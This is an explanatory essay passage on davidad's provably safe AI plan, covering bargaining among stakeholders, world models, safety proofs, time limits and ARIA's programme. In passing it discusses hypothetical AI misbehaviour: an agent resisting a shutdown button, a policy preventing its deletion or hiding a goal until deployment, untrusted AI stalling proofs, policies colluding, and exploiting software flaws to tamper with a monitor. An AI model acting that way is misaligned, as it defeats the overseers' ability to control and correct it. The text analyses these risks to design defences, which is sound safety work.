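A commenter on Lakin's compilation imagined an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everybody dies, even though the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. The commenter concluded that no finite list of rules can ensure humanity's survival. Lakin answered that if the AI had promised its support, withdrawing it would be a kind of theft. davidad has a better answer in his 2022 draft, where he wants *Q* to also guarantee a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. However, his AI has a time limit, so it will stop in any case. The list would also need to require that people can manage without the AI when it stops.

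Another commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post argued that prohibitions alone don't produce behaviour people would approve of, and suggested having language models propose policies in the role of a benevolent steward. davidad liked this suggestion but still wanted prohibitions good enough to avoid catastrophe. He never offered them as a complete ethics, and wrote that humanity will need something more ambitious in the long run. He proposed a stopgap because he didn't expect the more ambitious version to be ready in time.

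It is unclear how long the stopgap has to last. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad is optimistic about finding desiderata that keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody finds a better solution. They worry about relying on a partial list for decades while an AI carries out something as influential as a pivotal process. Yet in his draft, davidad suggests that the founding coalition might set the top-level policy's time limit to "some number of decades", after weighing the harm from locking in a policy for that long against the time needed to solve alignment properly. People can change course when the limit expires, provided, as he notes, that the specification has kept most of them physically and mentally intact. A list that misses slow harms, such as the gradual loss of skills in the example above, could be adequate for a month but disastrous over thirty years.

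### Choosing one policy

People will disagree about how much each desideratum matters, so training produces several policies, each for a different weighting of the desiderata. The bargaining solver calculates how much each policy is worth to each stakeholder. It discards any policy that is worse for everyone than some other policy, then chooses from the remaining ones, which economists call the Pareto frontier.

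Neither davidad's draft nor the 2023 post specifies the rule for that last choice. A few months later, davidad proposed the Nash bargaining solution. In an example with invented numbers, two regions share a river, and an AI could supply them with clean water in four ways. Each region has a fallback, which is what it gets without a deal. Nash's rule multiplies the two regions' gains over their fallbacks and selects the policy with the largest product.

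| Policy | Value upstream | Value downstream | Product with fallbacks 0 and 0 | Product with fallbacks 0 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 | Worse than no deal for downstream |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Discarded | Discarded |

Both regions prefer policy 2 to policy 4, so policy 4 is eliminated. With fallbacks of zero, policy 2 wins. Now suppose the downstream region finds another source of water worth 3, which raises its fallback to 3. Policy 2 then gives 5 × (4 − 3) = 5 and policy 3 gives 2 × (6 − 3) = 6, so policy 3 wins. The policies haven't changed, but the downstream region gets more because it would now lose less if the two regions failed to agree.

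### Who gets to bargain

Kolly and Segerie object that a political bargain would replace outer alignment, the task of giving an AI the right goal. Somebody would have to decide who the stakeholders are (such as countries, religions, companies or future generations), who represents them, how much weight each one gets and how to measure what they gain or lose. Kolly and Segerie hope that most stakeholders would put humanity's survival first and that red-teaming would remove harmful desiderata, but they are unsure how robust the approach is.

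The river example supports them, because each region can get its favourite policy by winning the argument about weights before the solver runs. A standard way to give a region more weight is to raise its gain to a power. If upstream has three times the weight of downstream and both fallbacks are zero, the first three products become 8³ × 1 = 512, 5³ × 4 = 500 and 2³ × 6 = 48, so policy 1 wins. If downstream has three times the weight, they are 8, 320 and 432, so policy 3 wins.

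The outcome also depends on measuring values accurately. If downstream multiplies all its values by ten, every product grows tenfold and the winner stays the same, so downstream gains nothing by exaggerating them all equally. But if it understates two policies, claiming that policy 2 is worth only 2 to it and policy 4 only 1, then policy 4 still drops out, policy 2's product falls to 10, and policy 3 wins with 12.

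The fallback is just as contentious. davidad suggested measuring gains against a "random dictator", a lottery in which each stakeholder has a chance of choosing for everybody. In the river example, a coin toss between the two regions' favourite policies is worth an average of 5 to upstream and 3.5 to downstream, and only policy 2 leaves neither region worse off than that. A commenter warned that the lottery would give enormous power to a few fanatics who want an AI to torture heretics, because everyone else would concede almost anything to avoid the risk of a fanatic winning. davidad answered that the dictator could choose only among policies that make nobody worse off than having no superintelligence, which rules out torture.

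The commenter then imagined two fanatics who between them consider everyone a heretic, and who can't tolerate any improvement in a heretic's life. Anything that helps anyone makes one of the two worse off, so no policy is left to choose. I think the commenter is right if everyone on Earth takes part in the bargaining and every preference counts. A coalition could ignore preferences for other people's suffering, or let only representatives bargain, but either would be a moral choice that the solver can't make for it. The commenter's remedy was to give each person influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts.

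davidad sees the bargain as a reason to join. In the annex he argues that decision-makers will find a coalition more acceptable than a race if they have a good account of how it will govern the resulting AI, and if that is better for everyone than the status quo. Governments could then defend limits on computing power as a matter of fairness as well as safety. He adds that the plan needs techniques from many different laboratories, which suits a shared programme like the International Space Station better than something like the Manhattan Project.

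All this depends, as he says, on decision-makers believing that they could win the race and still face a real chance of catastrophe. In the river example, suppose the downstream region is sure it would win a race, and values winning at 6 and a catastrophe at 0. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, its fallback is worth 3 and policy 3 wins. At 90%, its fallback is worth only 0.6 and policy 2 wins. Fear of catastrophe makes agreement easier, but it also gives the least worried party the best terms. davidad adds that somebody must still decide who gets high bargaining power, and he mentions citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. This begins to answer Kolly and Segerie's first two questions but leaves the other two open.

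### ARIA's work on consent and bargaining

In October 2024, ARIA offered £3.4 million for up to 18 months of work on such questions and planned another £1 million for studying the effects on society. It wanted ways for the public to deliberate about safety requirements, and bargaining rules for irreconcilable differences. It was also interested in "societal risk curves", which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. ARIA chose six teams, including Aviv Ovadya's, which works on public deliberation about AI specifications, and Markus Brill's, which applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, to people's safety preferences. In May 2026, Ammann still listed eliciting and aggregating preferences among the programme's open challenges, including cases where preferences are uncertain or only partly known.

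A later result from Brill's project bears on the question of weights. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study which options a society should consent to before anybody chooses among them. Each voter scores the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. Society can withhold consent from an option if too few people accept it, if it disproportionately disadvantages a minority, or if a clearly better option exists.

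To protect minorities, the researchers adapt a veto rule by the economist Hervé Moulin. A group of *s* voters out of *n* can block an option if none of them accepts it and they all prefer more than a fraction 1 − *s*/*n* of the options to it. With 100 voters and ten options, a group of 25 has to agree that at least eight options are better than the one it wants to block, so it can block the two it likes least. Moulin had shown that no rule can give groups more veto power than this without sometimes blocking every option.

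Such a rule would deal with the two fanatics. If a policy has to make everybody better off, one person can veto everything, but under this rule one voter among billions can block almost nothing. The protection depends, however, on who draws up the list of options. If somebody adds ten options that the group of 25 finds even worse, the group can block only its four worst out of twenty, so the two it originally feared may go through.

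Dong and colleagues prefer a variant in which a minority's power to block an option depends on how many voters accept that option. They also tested several rules on five datasets covering political elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral decisions. On every dataset, the rules that can violate one of the three principles in theory did so in practice. AI policies would be harder to vote on than election candidates, because voters would first have to understand how each policy would affect them.

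## Training a policy, proving it safe and deploying it for a limited time

Before stakeholders can choose between policies, developers have to train some and prove them safe. davidad's example of a task small enough to follow from beginning to end is having robots install solar panels without damaging animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, while talking to people only through a highly structured script. He thinks people could probably specify this without paralysing the AI, although solar panels won't end the acute risk period.

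First, a language model suggests rough strategies, such as fixing the rails to the roof before lifting any panels. Developers use these to initialise a neural network, because a robot that began with random movements might never fit a panel and so never earn a reward to learn from. Reinforcement learning then improves the network inside the world model, using a reward that combines the desiderata.

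The world model allows a range of outcomes for each action, and davidad's draft calls for a simulator that picks the worst ones for the current policy. If a gust of wind could come from any direction, the simulator makes it come from the direction the robot handles worst. Developers repeat the training with different weightings of the desiderata to produce the candidates for the bargaining.

Kolly and Segerie doubted that reinforcement learning was good enough for this. They pointed out that MuZero couldn't handle Stratego, a board game in which players can't see which of their opponent's pieces is which. A robot faces a similar problem when it can't see whether a beam is rotten. But DeepMind's DeepNash, another reinforcement-learning program, had already reached human expert level at Stratego in 2022. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play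 Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, then trained a far stronger program for a few thousand dollars. Both programs could practise under the game's exact rules, whereas a solar-panel robot only gets practice that good if the world model is accurate.

### From one step to a hundred

Suppose the robots take 100 steps to finish a roof and, according to the world model, the chance of dropping a panel is between 0.0001 and 0.0003 per step. The stakeholders allow a 2% risk for the whole job. If the chance per step is *p*, the chance of at least one accident in 100 steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>.

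| Risk per step | Risk over 100 steps | Within the 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00% | Yes |
| 0.0002 | 1.98% | Yes |
| 0.0003 | 2.96% | No |

A best guess of 0.0002 would narrowly pass, but the policy fails because the checker has to use the worst case in the credal set, which is 2.96%. The bound holds even if the risk changes from step to step, as long as it stays within the range.

The developers could train a more careful policy, or measure how often the grippers slip and try to narrow the range. If they showed that the risk never exceeds 0.0002 per step, the same policy would pass. They could also stop the robots earlier, since the worst-case risk after 67 steps is just under 2%. Stopping earlier makes the proof easier, but sending the robots back to finish the roof would raise the total risk to 2.96% again.

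In practice the risk depends on where a robot is and what it is doing, so a checker can work backwards from the end of the job. Let *W<sub>n</sub>*(*s*) be the highest chance of an accident within the next *n* steps, starting from state *s* and following policy π. It is 1 if the accident has already happened, and *W*<sub>0</sub>(*s*) is 0 otherwise. For every other case,

*W<sub>n</sub>*(*s*) = max Σ μ(*s*′) *W*<sub>*n*−1</sub>(*s*′),

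where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′ and the maximum is over every distribution μ that the world model allows after the policy's action. In the simple example, *W*<sub>1</sub> is 0.0003, *W*<sub>2</sub> is 0.0003 + 0.9997 × 0.0003, or about 0.0006, and *W*<sub>100</sub> is about 0.0296.

This is quick for one state, but a model with just 100 yes-or-no facts has more than 10<sup>30</sup> states. In the annex, a policy's choice can depend on everything it has done and observed so far, so the checker may have to track histories as well.

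### How untrusted AI can help with the proof

Checkers handle large models by checking many states at once. One method davidad wants to use is *branch and bound*. Suppose the checker starts with all weather together and gets a crude upper bound of 5% on the risk. That is too high, so it splits the weather into calm and windy, and gets 1.2% for calm and 3% for windy. It then splits the windy cases by wind direction and gets 1.6% and 1.9%. Every part is now below 2%, and the parts together cover all the weather in the model, so the policy passes.

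It is hard to know where to split. Splitting by the colour of the roof might have left both bounds at 5% and doubled the work. An AI can choose the split without anyone having to trust it, because verified code computes each bound and checks that no case is missing. Bad advice from the AI can waste years of computing time, but it can't falsely lower a bound from 3% to 1.9%.

Checking a finished proof is also much easier than finding it. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 and 97 work takes one multiplication. davidad would rely on a verified program to check the proof. People would have to understand that program in detail, but not the policy or the proof.

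The annex describes how to train an AI to guide the search. Researchers would take existing solvers such as Storm, PRISM and Z3, record what their hand-written heuristics do on many kinds of problems, and fine-tune a language model on the records. They would then replace the heuristics with the language model and train it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each problem it solves and giving a smaller reward the longer the solution takes.

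An AI in this role could still influence which policies pass by helping with some proofs and stalling on others. davidad considers this kind of work a "pretty ineffectual" channel for AIs to coordinate or seek power. Any policy that passed would still need a valid proof.

### What the certificate leaves to trust

A certificate shows that, in every model in the credal set, the probability of meeting each desideratum lies within a stated interval. *Why I find Davidad's plan interesting* describes this as a shift from dissecting an AI to evaluating its behaviour in a formal model of the place where it will work.

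Model checking has a big advantage over interpretability. Researchers can examine only the parts of a network they understand, whereas the checker works with all of it. It therefore doesn't matter why a policy might behave badly, whether because it learned an unintended goal or because it is hiding one until after deployment. In davidad's view, model checking could rule out the resulting behaviour entirely, relative to the specification.

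The safety proof depends on the world model and the desiderata being complete. If the world model leaves out rotten beams, a policy can have a valid safety proof and a robot can still fall through the roof. If the desiderata protect animals and buildings but not the neighbours' electricity supply, the policy may cut it off. People also have to trust the computer that runs the policy. Operators can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch the AI to a safe mode when the two diverge, but this doesn't help if the first divergence is already catastrophic.

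### Verified networks and verified software

In 2023, Kolly and Segerie were hopeful because neural network verification was progressing rapidly. Thanks to branch and bound, the best methods went from handling about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. But researchers had mostly used these methods to prove that small changes to one input, such as a few altered pixels, wouldn't change the network's answer. A robot's policy makes a decision, changes the world and then has to decide again, so a proof has to follow the network through all 100 steps. Researchers still mostly verify networks far smaller than the leading language models.

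Kolly and Segerie's example of model checking for reinforcement learning was COOL-MC, which they described as a way to prove properties of agents that play Atari games. The tool works with environments written as formal models, and it checks only the states that the trained agent can reach. Kolly and Segerie weren't sure that such methods could scale beyond simple environments within a few years. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) applied a similar method to language models that choose the actions. They tested it in small grid worlds, which are much simpler than a building site.

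Verification has gone further for ordinary software. The annex suggested, as an intermediate step, scaling up the process that had produced formally verified programs such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, which took 20 person-years to verify. Few programs are worth that much effort, but AI could greatly reduce it by writing the proofs. ARIA's cybersecurity call, part of the programme's change of direction, was meant to test how far this approach can go with production-grade systems.

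Success there would show that AI can find proofs that a simple program can check. It would be much weaker evidence that people can verify an AI's actions in the world, because source code precisely describes what a program does, while nobody has a comparable description of a physical object such as a roof.

### Undisclosed flaws and robot factories

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, asked in a comment whether the world model must include every undiscovered software flaw. In his deliberately modest example, he wanted a screen that reliably showed which Python program was running on his machine, but an AI could use an undisclosed flaw to tamper with the screen.

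Another reader had suggested rejecting any action that might exploit a flaw. Roger agreed that this seemed easier than proving the whole computer free of flaws, but he doubted that anyone would soon have a method with few enough false alarms to be competitive. The other reader acknowledged the tension between safety and competitiveness, since an AI that only had to be safe wouldn't need to do anything useful.

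The dispute continued in the comments on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper about a wider family of such approaches. A commenter argued that any world model, however conservative, would block all code if it couldn't distinguish an exploit from safe code, and that distinguishing them probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has. Somebody replied that a model needs to predict only what matters for the safety requirements. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting what its users will do.

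The commenter wanted an example where a new world model would allow a proof that conventional tools can't provide. The answer was a detailed model of the human body, which might let people prove that a chemical is safe to swallow. This is a good example of a proof people would want, but nobody has built the model. Roger's own problem would be easier if AI made verified software much cheaper, but a guarantee for his screen would still need proofs about all the software and hardware it depends on.

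A reviewer of the 2023 post proposed a harder test than solar panels: a provably safe robot factory. The reviewer found it quite implausible that anyone could build and run one under the plan, but considered it about the minimum that would make the AI useful. The reviewer also asked about household robots, software that people run on their own computers, and newly designed objects. In all these cases, the product ends up in places its designer doesn't control. A proof about the factory could cover the machines on the assembly line but not what a finished robot does in someone's home.

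davidad concedes that the likeliest way for his approach to fail is that the AI does nothing. The solar-panel job may avoid this because the robots have a fixed task and hardly interact with people. But the reviewer was asking about tasks with enough economic value to make the plan worth its cost.

### The cost of waiting

Every step of training uses the world model, and the checker then has to analyze the same model. Kolly and Segerie warned that if the simulation takes a lot of computing power, the laboratories' pause in building larger models might have to last longer than a year. One commenter doubted that a version aiming for only 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI would be tempting enough without worldwide enforcement.

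Kolly and Segerie cite Airbus models that have never had a severe accident and the more than fifty nuclear power plants of the French company EDF as evidence that people can carry out safety projects on this scale. These are encouraging examples of careful engineering, but a laboratory in an AI race would fear losing the market for good if a competitor deployed an unproven system first. An airline doesn't face a comparable risk if a competitor flies an uncertified aircraft.

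Segerie later suggested that the plan might "decay gracefully" into a less demanding approach called constructability, which keeps traditional software engineering but gives up formal verification and the guarantee it was meant to provide.

### From the laboratory to the roof

People examine the policy before deploying it. If it has a certificate, they can concentrate on errors in the world model and the desiderata. Suppose testers find that the robots drop panels on a real practice roof much more often than the certificate allows. The proof may be correct, but the world model needs to be corrected. In davidad's draft, the stakeholders then decide whether to deploy the policy by weighted majority vote, or by another procedure that a weighted majority prefers.

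The policy they approve decides which roof comes next and leaves the physical work to narrow agents, such as one that grips a panel and another that tightens bolts. These agents train in simulators that cover a small part of the world model in finer detail. Separate modules combine the readings from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the situation and pass it to the agents. This separation makes the system more robust but may reduce its performance. The high-level policy may need no sensors, only reports of whether each agent has succeeded.

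After people have approved the high-level policy, it trains some of its agents, so the original certificate can't be about those particular networks. Either the proof must hold for any agent the policy might produce, or a checker must approve each new agent before it starts work.

### Time limits

Kolly and Segerie give one minute as an example of a narrow agent's time limit. Suppose the bolt-tightening agent acts once a second and earns 1 point per step up to step 60, then loses 10 points for every further step. It earns 60 points if it stops at step 60, but only 60 − 50 = 10 if it runs for five more steps. It also has to reach a safe shutdown state, so it can't freeze with a loose panel in its gripper.

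This is a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button. A capable agent that expects to lose points when people press a button may have a reason to stop them from pressing it. A timer runs out whatever people do, but it doesn't help if something goes wrong earlier, at step 20 for example. A penalty during training also doesn't guarantee that the finished agent will stop, but developers could make "has shut down by step 60" a formal requirement and have the checker test it like any other.

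The plan would ideally limit agents in other ways as well:

- An agent works only in one part of the environment, such as a single roof.
- It works at one level of abstraction, so an agent that tightens bolts doesn't plan the electricity grid.
- It leaves complex perception and movement to agents with smaller roles.
- Several policies must agree before anything happens, like the triple-redundant systems in aircraft.
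- It respects the boundaries of existing entities.

Agreement between policies is less reassuring when their errors are correlated. If three policies each wrongly approve a dangerous action 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will approve it once in a million cases. But policies trained in the same world model share its mistakes. They might also collude, though davidad thinks developers can make this very unlikely with large ensembles and careful design.

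Kolly and Segerie see deleting the high-level policy and starting again as a way to deal with bugs, not misalignment, presumably because a misaligned policy might prevent people from deleting it.

Kolly and Segerie give a week as an example of a time limit for the high-level policy, whereas davidad's draft allows decades. The difference matters a great deal for the proof. A worst-case risk of 0.1% per week might seem acceptable, but over thirty years it would add up to about 79%. To stay below 2% over that period, a coalition would need a weekly risk of about 0.0013%. Weekly deployments would let people correct the model between runs, but the risks would still add up.

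Gabin Kolly wrote that, "if time-bounded RL indeed works", the agent will have no further effect on the world after its time is up, and people can then judge the results and train another agent if they are unhappy. This can only mean that the agent stops acting. Deleting the policy would leave the panels on the roof, and any software the agent has written might keep running. The "planetary-scale infrastructure" that davidad's draft envisages the AI building in an initial period would also remain. During that period, the desiderata would apply only to the difference the AI's own actions make.

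A proof could cover these later effects if the trajectories it considers continue after the shutdown, but somebody has to decide for how long. A badly fixed panel might hold for five years and then fall on someone in a storm, so a useful certificate for the bolt-tightening agent would have to cover years of weather and repairs as well as the agent's one minute of work.
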